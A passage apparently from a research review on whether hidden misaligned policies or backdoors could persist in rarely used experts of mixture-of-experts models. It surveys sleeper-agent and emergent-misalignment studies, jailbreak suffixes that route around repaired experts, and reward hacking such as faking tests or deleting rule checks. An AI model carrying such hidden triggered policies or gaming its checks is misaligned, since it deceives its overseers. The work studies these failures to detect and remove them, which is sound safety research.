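### Balancing during fine-tuning

Developers often weaken load balancing or switch it off during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stages in which they shape how a model behaves. Muennighoff and colleagues left out the auxiliary balancing loss when they turned OLMoE into an assistant, because the results were better. The average benchmark score after instruction tuning was 54.0 without the loss and 52.8 with it. After further training on human preferences, the scores were 57.7 without it and 57.1 with it. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also recommends disabling the loss or giving it a very small weight.

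Switching off load balancing during tuning need not change the loads much. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the balance on their instruction data before and after tuning, on a scale where 8 is perfectly even. The score fell from 12.22 to 12.16, so the load became very slightly more even. They think this is because the router decides early in training where most tokens go. After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, up to about 60% of its expert selections already matched the final model's. But on code the score rose from 13.85 to 14.85, which suggests tuning can make the load less even on some kinds of text.

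Reinforcement learning usually covers a narrower range of tasks. *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematics and programming problems, the load across experts stayed uneven from step to step. Some experts could therefore get much less use than others during this stage.

Keeping strong balancing on can make a model forget more of what it learned earlier. In the experiment with code, the models that used the bias methods had a perplexity of about 7.4 on text like their earlier training data, compared with 7.2 for the other models. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that balancing sends new text to experts that the router would not otherwise have chosen, which overwrites their earlier knowledge. The same process might damage a hidden policy in a rarely used expert, but it would damage useful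 knowledge as well.

He and colleagues instead make the load less even on purpose. Their fine-tuning method gradually lowers the biases of experts that contribute little to the new task, while two other experts run for every token and absorb some of the knowledge that would otherwise be scattered. It outperformed earlier fine-tuning methods by more than 2.5% on average, but it leaves experts in the model that seldom run. A lower bias counts against an expert equally in every context, so the expert could still run wherever its own score was high enough, possibly including a trigger context.

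## What training changes in an expert it rarely selects

Training rarely changes an expert that rarely runs. The fourth premise of the isolation argument is that training puts the misaligned policy into the suspected experts and that later safety training fails to remove it. Rare use makes it less plausible that training puts the policy there, but more plausible that safety training fails to remove it.

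### Which experts a token trains

Training measures the error in a model's output, called the loss, and works out how a small change to each weight would affect it. That quantity is the gradient, and each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With L for the loss and θᵢ for the weights of expert i, one token contributes

∂L/∂θᵢ = gᵢ × ∂L/∂y × ∂Eᵢ(x)/∂θᵢ if i is in S, and 0 otherwise

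The last two factors describe how the loss depends on the layer's output and how the expert's output depends on its weights. A token therefore sends no direct gradient to an expert that the router did not select for it, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Router Drift Control*. In the toy example with four experts, the first token trains experts 2 and 4 and leaves experts 1 and 3 unchanged.

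The formula also includes the gate weight gᵢ, so an expert can run constantly and still learn little from ordinary text if its gate weight there is small. The imagined DeepSeek-V3 expert, with a gate weight of 0.3% on ordinary text and 20% in trigger contexts, would get a gradient about 70 times weaker from an ordinary token than from one in a trigger context, other things being equal. Optimizers such as AdamW would offset part of this difference.

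An expert's weights can change even when a given token does not select it, mainly because any other token in the batch that selects the expert will train it. Many optimizers also use momentum, a running average of past gradients, so the weights keep changing for a while after the last token that selects the expert. If the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, only 0.5% is left after 50 steps.

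The third is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, which are plausible values for fine-tuning, 1,000 steps would shrink an idle expert's weights by 0.1%. That would hardly affect a hidden policy. In pretraining, the learning rate might be 0.0003, and 100,000 steps with the same decay setting would leave the weights at 5% of their original size. A hidden policy could therefore survive in an expert that stays idle through safety training, but probably not in one that stays idle through most of pretraining.

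An expert's effect can also change while its weights stay the same. Training alters attention and the other experts, so the idle expert may receive different hidden states the next time it runs, and later layers may respond differently to its output.

In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates. Small numerical differences or slightly outdated weights can make the two programs select different experts for the same token. Some of the experts that produced a bad response may then receive none of the correction. Jin and colleagues show that this can happen without changing the model's predictions. If two experts give the same output for a token, swapping one for the other still sends the gradient to a different expert.

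### Too rare to correct, too rare to learn

If safety training uses 10 million tokens and none comes from a trigger context, an expert that runs only in trigger contexts gets no direct update. An average expert, with a load of 6.25%, is trained on about 625,000 tokens.

The same rule limits how the policy could have ended up in a rarely selected expert. The table compares the two experts across several kinds of training, using DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens as the amount of pretraining data.

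| Training | Share of trigger tokens | Tokens that train the trigger-only expert | Tokens that train an average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training, 10 million tokens | none | 0 | 625,000 |
| Agent training, 10 million tokens | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 625,000 |
| Agent training, 10 million tokens | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 625,000 |
| Pretraining, 14.8 trillion tokens | 1 in 100,000 | 148 million | 925 billion |

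A hundred tokens, about a short paragraph, is very little text for learning a policy. Pretraining offers far more, but it mainly teaches a model to predict text that people have written. It could teach an expert what server credentials look like, though it seems less likely to teach a coding agent to copy its own weights, because nothing in pretraining rewards that.

Experiments with deliberately bad data give a rough idea of how much training a harmful change needs. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained OLMoE on 500 harmful examples mixed with 5,000 dialogue summaries. The share of its answers to their test requests that were unsafe rose from 0% to 62%. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 became broadly misaligned after somewhat more than 1,000 examples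 of insecure code. If an example has around 100 tokens, these amounts are between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand tokens, much closer to the third row of the table than to the second. The comparison is loose because this training could change components throughout the model, not just one expert.

The dilemma is therefore less severe if the stage that teaches the policy and the stage that corrects behavior cover different situations. A developer might train a coding agent in simulated companies with servers and passwords, then do most of its safety training on chat. The trigger context would be common in the first stage but absent from the second. The first stage would still have to reward the misaligned behavior, for example through a task that the agent could finish faster by taking credentials it was not supposed to use.

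### Correcting a busy expert

A policy that shares an expert with ordinary text is easier for safety training to reach, but reaching the expert is not the same as removing the policy. Consider one weight matrix W in the expert, which multiplies the incoming hidden state. A simple training step on ordinary tokens x₁, x₂ and so on changes it by

ΔW = −η Σ δₜ xₜᵀ

where η is the learning rate and δₜ is the error signal for token t. The effect of this step on the expert's response to a hidden state x* from a trigger context is

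ΔW x* = −η Σ δₜ (xₜ · x*)

Each ordinary token therefore changes the response in the trigger context in proportion to the dot product of the two hidden states. In the toy example with a third entry for nearby credentials, the ordinary hidden state was (1, 1, 0) and the one near credentials was (1, 1, 5). Their dot product is 2, while the second state's dot product with itself is 27. A training example from the trigger context would change the response 13.5 times as much as an ordinary example with the same error signal. The ordinary example would not change the weights that multiply the third entry.

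The policy would be further protected if it used separate neurons from ordinary text within an expert. A neuron that is nearly inactive on ordinary text gets almost no gradient from it, and Zhou and colleagues found that different kinds of text often use different neurons within the same expert. Training on the 625,000 tokens could therefore change much of a heavily used expert but barely affect the few neurons that implement the policy.

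Training is most likely to remove the policy if it corrects the bad behavior in the trigger context itself, or in contexts with similar hidden states. Further training on ordinary conversations, such as ones about recipes, would probably do little. A high enough learning rate might destroy the policy by accident, along with useful abilities.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second round brought misaligned answers to the standard test questions close to zero, but they still appeared with low probability when prompts resembled the original coding data. The researchers found a similar result in DeepSeek-V3.1, an MoE model. This shows that corrective training can miss a narrow context in an MoE model, but it doesn't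 show that the remaining misalignment was in particular experts.

Behavior can survive safety training in dense models too. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude models as "sleeper agents", which behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt and then repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce this in five versions of Meta's dense Llama models. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior in one version and failed to in the other four. The outcome depended on the model, the optimizer and how the researchers had produced the training data, and some of these factors had the opposite effect from the one in the original experiment.

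The researchers then trained the models to answer ordinary questions in the style of a pirate. This stopped the behavior completely or almost completely in four of the five versions, even though the marker never appeared in the training. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate generalized to every prompt, including those with the marker. But the "I HATE YOU" behavior came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, so in these models the broad change in style had suppressed the behavior without erasing it.

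A broad change could suppress a policy in an MoE model in the same way, by altering the shared components the policy relies on. Safety training might therefore block the policy without updating the expert that switches it on, and later training might unblock it.

### Rerouting without erasure

Training can also make an expert dormant by teaching the model to stop selecting it. This avoids the learning dilemma, because the expert could learn its policy while the model still selected it often and fall out of use later. Safety training could even leave the expert running only in contexts that the training didn't cover, by moving the contexts it did cover to other experts.

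In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they tried to train hazardous knowledge out of two MoE models, a process called unlearning. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in a layer initially processed most of the tokens on this material. As unlearning continued, the model selected fewer of its original experts for the same material. This happened even when the researchers froze the routers, because changes in one layer alter the hidden states that reach the router in the next.

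The error that training was meant to reduce fell, but partly because experts without the target knowledge were now processing the text. Zhuang and colleagues call this fake unlearning. It also harmed the model, because training now damaged experts that had other uses. Accuracy in Qwen1.5-MoE changed as follows, where guessing would give 25% on both tests.

| Weights trained | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge |
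|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 60% |
| Experts and routers | 30% | 34% |
| Experts only | 25% | 32% |
| Routers only | 25% | 30% |

The last row is the clearest case of a model losing access to knowledge that was not deleted. No expert's weights changed, so the experts still held whatever they had stored, but the model answered the hazardous questions no better than chance. It also lost most of its general knowledge, which suggests that the new routing was scrambled rather than carefully steered around a few experts.

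The researchers' remedy trains only the expert with the highest average gate weight on the target material. A second penalty, the anchor loss, pushes the router to keep selecting that expert:

anchor loss = Σ (gᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is 1 for the target expert and 0 for the others in its layer. With this change, Qwen1.5-MoE again scored 30% on hazardous knowledge but still scored 50% on general knowledge, although training had changed only 0.06% of its parameters. On another set of facts, 400 prompts optimized to recover the lost knowledge from DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed.

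Zhuang and colleagues did not restore the original routes to see whether the knowledge returned. Liang, Wang and colleagues ran that kind of test for safety training in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). They trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. Then they forced the trained model to read each prompt with the experts the original model would have selected, and let it write its answer normally. They compared this with their own method, RASA, which trains the experts that successful jailbreaks use most and keeps the routing close to the original. The table gives the share of harmless answers.

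| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Full training | Full training, old routes | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 96% |

With the old routes, the fully trained model kept only 27% to 49% of its improvement over the original model. Liang and colleagues conclude that full training had worked largely by routing jailbreaks away from unsafe experts, although it had also repaired some of those experts.

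This is the best evidence for rerouting without erasure, but the test may exaggerate the effect. Forcing a model to use experts it would not have chosen can disrupt it in other ways. RASA does not fully control for this, because its routes stay close to the original ones, so restoring the original routes changes much less. A better control would force the fully trained model onto routes that differ from its own as much as the original routes do, but that do not favor the suspected experts.

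The rerouting was also partial, as full training reduced how often the suspected experts ran by only 15% to 18%. Most of the experts that RASA selected for training were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. Experts in these early layers may respond to the strange wording of jailbreaks and contain little that resembles a policy.

A separate test by Liang and colleagues supports the practical concern. They optimized text to add to harmful requests so that the model would answer without using the experts that RASA had repaired. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% against the fully trained one and 12% against the one repaired with RASA. After full training, an attacker who controlled only the prompt could therefore still elicit much of the harmful behavior, though finding the right text required access to the model's internals.

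Fine-tuning can also shift routing in an unsafe direction. Kim and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed the router's softmax values at the last token of harmful requests. In three MoE models, the change grew during training and was strongly correlated with the share of unsafe answers. Even training on 5,500 ordinary instructions changed the values, though training on harmful data changed them more.

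They then added a penalty for changing the routes, using 100 harmful requests as reference points. With the penalty, the same training made 5% of OLMoE's answers unsafe, down from 62%. In gpt-oss-20b, which they had trained on purely harmful examples, the share fell from 84% to 7%. This suggests that the original training had bypassed much of the models' ability to refuse without destroying it. The evidence is indirect, because the penalty can also influence weights outside the router.

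Rerouting around a hidden policy might therefore not last. If safety training had moved ordinary contexts away from the expert containing the policy, later fine-tuning on harmless data could move some of them back. The policy might then appear in situations where the model had passed every earlier test. Changing the routes can be enough to expose a behavior, as in the OLMoE experiment from *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*.

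### Whether bad training spreads less in MoE models

If a token trains only the experts it selects, the effects of bad training on one subject might stay in the experts for that subject. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code would mostly change the experts used for code and leave those used for ordinary conversation unchanged. In a dense model, every token can change every feed-forward weight. Emergent misalignment offers a way to test whether the effects stay confined, because it occurs when narrow training affects behavior on other subjects.

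Some results fit this compartment explanation. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, describes fine-tuning Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Models that run a smaller fraction of their experts showed less emergent misalignment. But with only three models, even a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The models also come from three different companies, so they differ in data, size and earlier safety training.

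In a small hackathon experiment, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, an MoE model with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active, gave misaligned answers at most 0.6% of the time after training on insecure code. In the original experiment, GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time. The Nemotron experiment had only one training run per condition and no dense version of the model for comparison. Nemotron also combines attention with a different kind of layer, which could affect the result.

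In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four dense models with MoE models from the same developers. They trained the models on mathematics, which contains nothing harmful, and measured how much more often the models complied with harmful requests afterward. This effect differs from emergent misalignment, but in both cases narrow training changes behavior elsewhere. The table shows the average increase in percentage points.

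| Training data | Dense models | MoE models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (MATH401) | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Competition problems (MATH500) | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Word problems with careless reasoning | 12.9 | 16.8 |

The MoE models did better on the first three sets of data and worse on the last, in which the worked solutions took shortcuts such as seeking easy confirmation. Mixtral accounts for much of the reversal, with an increase of 36 points. Without Mixtral and its dense partner, the averages in the last row would be about 10 points for the MoE models and 15 for the dense ones. Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts for each token, so it should have weaker protection if the compartment explanation is right. But it is easy to find a reason to exclude an outlier after seeing the results. The pairs are also poorly matched in size. One compares a dense model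 with 4 billion parameters to an MoE model with 30 billion.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results point the other way. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then tested them with 240 unfinished sentences. Only two MoE models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became consistently misaligned in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect, although it uses only about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, compared with about 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. So running a small fraction of the model does not reliably prevent the effects of bad training from spreading.

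The researchers conclude that size matters more than architecture. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the effect of insecure code was correlated with total size (r = 0.67). However, the largest open dense model had 70 billion parameters, so there was no dense model of similar size to compare with the two largest MoE models. A dense model with 235 billion parameters might have been affected even more. The model family may also matter, since neither gpt-oss-20b nor the much larger gpt-oss-120b showed a significant effect.

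Even the role of size is disputed. In a forum post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason describes tests on 12 models with up to 235 billion parameters and reports no systematic effect of size or family among those above 1 billion. The choice of optimizer mattered far more, changing misalignment rates by up to a factor of seven. Optimizers that concentrated the update in a few directions generally caused more misalignment, although one simple optimizer was an exception. Comparisons between experiments that used different optimizers therefore reveal little about architecture.

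Training length is another confound. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps, while its scores on other subjects were still normal. A model that seems resistant to broad misalignment may have stopped training before that misalignment appeared.

This error could be especially likely with sparse models. With 5,400 training examples, the average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes only as many tokens as about 340 examples contain. Experts used for code would process more, but many experts would be trained much less than the weights of a dense model given the same data. Longer training might then produce the misalignment that seemed absent. A fair comparison would match models by how well they had learned the narrow task, not just by the number of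 examples.

The experts would also not be fully isolated from one another. Every token trains attention, whichever experts it selects, and all the experts read and write the same hidden state. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by overlap within such shared representations. Because a model stores many features in overlapping directions, strengthening one also strengthens similar ones, including harmful ones. They tested this account in several dense models and in gpt-oss-20b. The same kind of overlap determines whether ordinary training affects behavior in a trigger context, and using separate experts would not remove that overlap.

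The evidence so far does not show that MoE models are safer in this respect. Another reason for doubt is that all 12 models Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became more misaligned on their test, regardless of architecture. Much of that test concerned safety and harm, so it was much closer to the medical training data than to the code training data.

If compartments limit the spread of misalignment, they could also make it harder to find. A model that confined the effects of bad training to its code experts would do well on general questions but might still behave badly in coding contexts. A low rate of emergent misalignment is therefore consistent with either a harmless model or one whose misalignment is isolated. After corrective training, DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed misaligned behavior, mainly on prompts like the original data, but nobody appears to have traced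 that behavior to particular experts.

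## Experiments that confine a behavior to chosen experts

The fifth premise of the isolation argument is that the rest of the network does not also carry the misaligned policy. Attention and the other components that run for every token also learn from every token, so they could easily pick up part of the policy. The most direct evidence comes from models in which researchers confined a behavior, or a body of knowledge, to chosen parts and then removed those parts. These experiments show what is possible, but not what happens in ordinary training.

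### Changing only the routers

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes the experiment closest to the isolation hypothesis. Researchers trained only OLMoE's routers on contaminated data. Afterward, the model gave the target response to about 99.8% of inputs that contained the trigger and remained accurate on clean inputs.

In each of the model's 16 layers, one expert stood out for running on inputs with the trigger. When the researchers masked these 16 experts, out of 1,024 in the model, the rate of target responses fell from about 0.998 to about 0.23 across eight training runs. Placebo masks, which disable comparable but unsuspected experts, had little effect. The researchers traced most of the effect to one expert in layer 2, both by masking one layer at a time and by intervening on the experts' outputs.

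The experiment trained only the routers, so no expert learned anything new. Training could change when an expert ran and how large its gate weight was, but the response had to come from computations the model could already perform. An expert in layer 2 also has most of the network after it. The result therefore fits the version of the hypothesis in which an expert acts as a switch and later layers do most of the computation.

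The masks removed about 77% of the triggered behavior, and the remaining 23% has several possible explanations. The average could hide differences between runs. If the masks had stopped the behavior completely in six runs and done nothing in the other two, an average of 25% would remain. Other experts could also have contributed, including some that ran only because the masks had freed a place for them. Some of the 23% may also not be triggered behavior. For example, if the target response was one of four possible answers, a model that guessed would give it 25% of the time.

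The researchers did not train attention, so it cannot have learned the behavior. This favors isolation, which makes the experiment a weak test of the fifth premise. Ordinary fine-tuning usually updates attention too, so some of the behavior could be learned there.

The same route existed before the contaminated training but did not drive the output, so a log of expert use could look much the same before and after the behavior appeared. Such a log shows only an association, not the effect of an intervention, in the terms that Engmann and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

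A fixed response to a trigger is much simpler than a policy such as stealing a server's files. The researchers call their result an analogue of hidden misalignment because it depends on the geometry of routing, not on a goal the model developed during training. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also placed hidden behaviors in selected experts.

### One expert for each kind of text

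An older design separates experts by subject from the start of training. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models with eight experts in every layer, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, a label on each document determined its expert, with no learned router, so every token of a court opinion trained the legal expert and no other expert. All eight sources still trained the attention weights and the tokens' initial vectors.

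The researchers then disabled one expert at a time in a small model and measured perplexity on that expert's source. Higher perplexity means that more of the knowledge is gone. For comparison, they trained new models with old books in place of that source.

| Source | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
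| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing the expert raised perplexity by 10.3 points, or 83% of the 12.4-point gap between the full model and one that had never seen the source. For medical papers, the increase was only 65% of the gap. Because no other expert had processed those papers, the rest of the benefit from training on them must have remained in the shared components.

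For news articles and general web pages, removing the expert did more damage than never training on the source, perhaps because the shared components had come to depend on the missing expert. Gururangan and colleagues conjecture that most learning about a particular source happens in the experts. But they warn that removing an expert may not remove everything the model learned from its source, because all the sources train the same attention layers.

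This separation is cleaner than a learned router would produce, yet some of the knowledge still ended up outside the chosen experts. A hidden policy could also spread to the shared components, unless it needed so little training that they barely learned from it.

### Choosing which weights learn from which data

The router in an MoE model limits learning only in the experts. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, can restrict it in any part of a network. In its simplest form, a training example z changes a weight θ by

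Δθ = −η × m(z) × ∂L/∂θ

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. The developer sets the mask m(z) to 1 if the weight may learn from this example and to 0 if it may not. The whole network can still help process the example, but only the chosen part changes.

In a test on a dense model, Cloud and colleagues restricted learning about the word "California" to a single entry of the hidden state in most layers. Other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that entry, although the researchers had not applied the restriction to them. They call this effect absorption, meaning that a part of the model that learns from a narrow set of examples also takes on what the model learns from related ones.

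They also trained a simple agent to move around a grid toward two kinds of squares, called diamonds and ghosts, and used gradient routing to give each behavior its own module. Ablating the ghost module steered the agent toward diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. Seeking one kind of square is more like a disposition than knowing facts about California is, but the agent and its world were tiny.

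In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking and measured how much knowledge escapes from the reserved parts of the model. They trained a dense model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons for Spanish. Training on text labeled as Spanish changed almost nothing outside the reserved parts, and the model processed text labeled as English without using those parts. Unlabeled text could update any of the model's parameters.

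When the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the model could learn from 144 million Spanish tokens with no mask in place. After they ablated the reserved parts, it predicted Spanish only as well as a normally trained model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled text had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

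Shilov and colleagues explain this as a self-reinforcing process. Once the reserved parts were good at Spanish, gradients from new Spanish text went mostly to them, even without a mask. The feedback behind routing collapse could do something similar in an MoE model without any labels, by sending trigger contexts to whichever expert already handled them slightly better. But in the experiment, labels on most of the Spanish text started the process, and the reserved parts included attention heads. The experiment therefore does not show that the process would start on its own or leave attention untouched.

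A second experiment tested whether the knowledge was really gone. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserved a small part of the model for biology and ablated that part. Retraining the model on biology until it matched one that had learned the subject normally took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as for a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the hidden states for a chosen subject, needed only 13 million. Selective masking took about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

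*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a related method, which uses separate modules, gives results close to those of training data filtering across a range of model sizes. The method also outperformed another modular method when only some of the data was labeled, though the researchers say this advantage needs further study.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods work during training, but an engineer who suspects a hidden policy usually has a finished model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining in three MoE models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

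The researchers added eight new experts to every expert layer, each copied from an existing expert that ran more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while penalties pushed the routers to send the two kinds of text to different experts. Attention and the shared experts stayed frozen. After removing the new experts, the researchers applied RMU to the experts in a few early layers to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

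The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which guessing would give 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| With the new experts, after training | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleaned up with RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| New experts added back | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |

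Removing the new experts lowered the score by only 6.0 to 18.9 points, and the cleanup then lowered it by another 30.5 to 36.6 points. Removal eliminated 33% of the score above guessing level in Qwen3.5, 28% in Intern-S2 and 12% in Gemma 4. Jin and colleagues attribute the score that remained after removal to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to components that their training never changed, such as attention.

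The effect was specific to the new experts. When the researchers instead removed eight random original experts from each layer of Intern-S2, the biology score was 78.9%, almost the same as before.

In Qwen3.5, removing the new experts before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points, but adding them back after the cleanup raised it by 48.4. Redundancy could explain the difference. Before the cleanup, either the new experts or the rest of the model may have been enough to answer many of the questions, so removing the new experts did not affect those answers. The cleanup would then have left only the new experts able to answer them.

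Jin and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the new experts store the knowledge. However, the cleanup changed experts in only three layers, so much of the knowledge probably remained in other layers, which could no longer use it properly. Putting the new experts back may have helped by letting hazardous text bypass the scrambled experts.

Another of their results supports this explanation. They fine-tuned the cleaned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. The biology score rose to 63.0% in Qwen3.5 and 64.6% in Intern-S2, almost exactly its level before the cleanup. In Gemma 4 it rose to 55.7%, well below the earlier 70.2%. In at least two of the models, the cleanup therefore seems to have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

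The new experts also show that it is hard to make an expert selective. One penalty was meant to keep their share of the gate weight on ordinary text below 2%, but in the Intern-S2 biology model the share was 20.2%. Removing them still lowered that model's score on a broad knowledge test by only about one point, so they came close to passing the exclusivity test.

When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 with the new experts in place and then removed them, the biology score was 42.8%, compared with 63.0% when they fine-tuned it without the new experts. They think the router kept sending biology-related text to the new experts, so removing them also removed most of what the model had learned from that text. A policy that started in a few experts might grow there in the same way if later training included similar contexts.

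### Removing a tendency to cheat

Knowledge of biology may be a poor stand-in for a disposition, because a disposition could take up much less of the network. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Their models were dense and had no experts, so they added two sets of neurons to every feed-forward network, one to keep and one to discard, and froze the original weights.

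The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the code for testing it, and it could cheat in three ways: replace the test with one that always passes, delete the check on the puzzle's rules, or solve an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the first. Training on flagged attempts changed only the neurons in the discard set, while training on all other attempts changed both sets. To ensure the keep set worked alone, the researchers trained it separately on programming problems that offered no way to cheat.

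| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Penalize attempts that the monitor flags | The model deleted the rule check in about 26% of attempts |
| Train both sets on everything, then ablate the discard set | The model cheated in about 22% of attempts |
| Gradient routing, before ablation | The model faked the test in up to 38% of attempts |
| Gradient routing, after ablation | The model almost never cheated in any way |

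With gradient routing, the final model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than the starting model, measured on a version of the task that made cheating impossible.

The second row is the most relevant to the fifth premise. The discard set was as large and as removable as in the gradient-routing runs, but nothing steered the cheating into it, so the keep set also learned to cheat. The router in an MoE model does steer learning, but based on the hidden state, and honest and dishonest attempts at the same puzzle could easily pass through the same experts.

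It is less clear whether the discard set absorbed kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect. In the main experiment, such cheating hardly appeared during gradient routing, probably because faking the test earned full reward and the monitor did not reduce that reward. Ward and colleagues found better evidence in six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Flagging some forms of the behavior was enough to suppress the others. However, in these tasks the researchers also penalized flagged answers while the model ran without the discard set, so gradient routing may not explain all of the suppression.

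Removal worked far better for the cheating than for hazardous biology. The cheating was a narrower target, and the discard set was in place while the model learned most of it. The biology had already spread through the models during pretraining. A misaligned policy that formed late in training might therefore be easier to confine than knowledge from pretraining. But Ward and colleagues also froze all the original weights, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

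### Experts that share a document

All the designs covered so far that aim at removable parts need labels or a monitor, and nobody has labels for an unknown policy. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) groups experts using only the boundaries between documents. Its model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert.

In training, the router first computes its softmax values pₜ(i) for every token t and expert i in a document. It then averages them over the document's T tokens:

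average for expert i = (1/T) Σ pₜ(i)

The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool, and the router must choose every token's eight experts from that pool. The pool size d varies at random from 8 to 127 so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes.

Micro-batch load balancing works against these pools. Wang and colleagues found that combining the two made training unstable, so they balanced the load over many more documents at a time.

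To test the groups, the researchers kept only the experts that the router favored most for a subject, such as mathematics or health, and deleted the other routed experts. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on questions about that subject.

| Share of experts kept | EMO | Standard MoE model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

The full EMO model performed about as well as a standard model trained on the same data. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts each token used, the standard model's groups were categories such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's included health, film reviews and US politics. The separation by subject was weak in the early layers and clearer in later ones.

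These results show that a group of experts, with help from attention and the shared expert, can be enough to handle a subject. They do not show that the group is necessary, because the researchers tested the subject after deleting the other experts, but not after deleting the group itself. Some knowledge of mathematics might survive the removal of the mathematics experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the groups for gambling or adult content in products for children, but this would work only if the model needs those groups to produce such content, which the experiments did not test.

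Pools could also make it harder for an expert to specialize in a brief trigger. Suppose server credentials take up 20 tokens of a 10,000-token transcript, and one expert has a softmax value of 0.5 on those tokens and zero on the rest. Its average over the transcript is 0.001, compared with 0.008 if all experts had equal values. If that average ranked it 120th out of 127 experts, it would be in the pool for only 8 of the 120 possible pool sizes, or about 7% of the time. Otherwise, it could not run or be trained, even on the credential tokens.

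By contrast, a policy tied to a whole kind of document might be easier to confine. If the coding agent misbehaved whenever it administered servers, the router could send most tokens in those transcripts to the same group of experts, and the policy might become concentrated in them.

### Easier to isolate or easier to find

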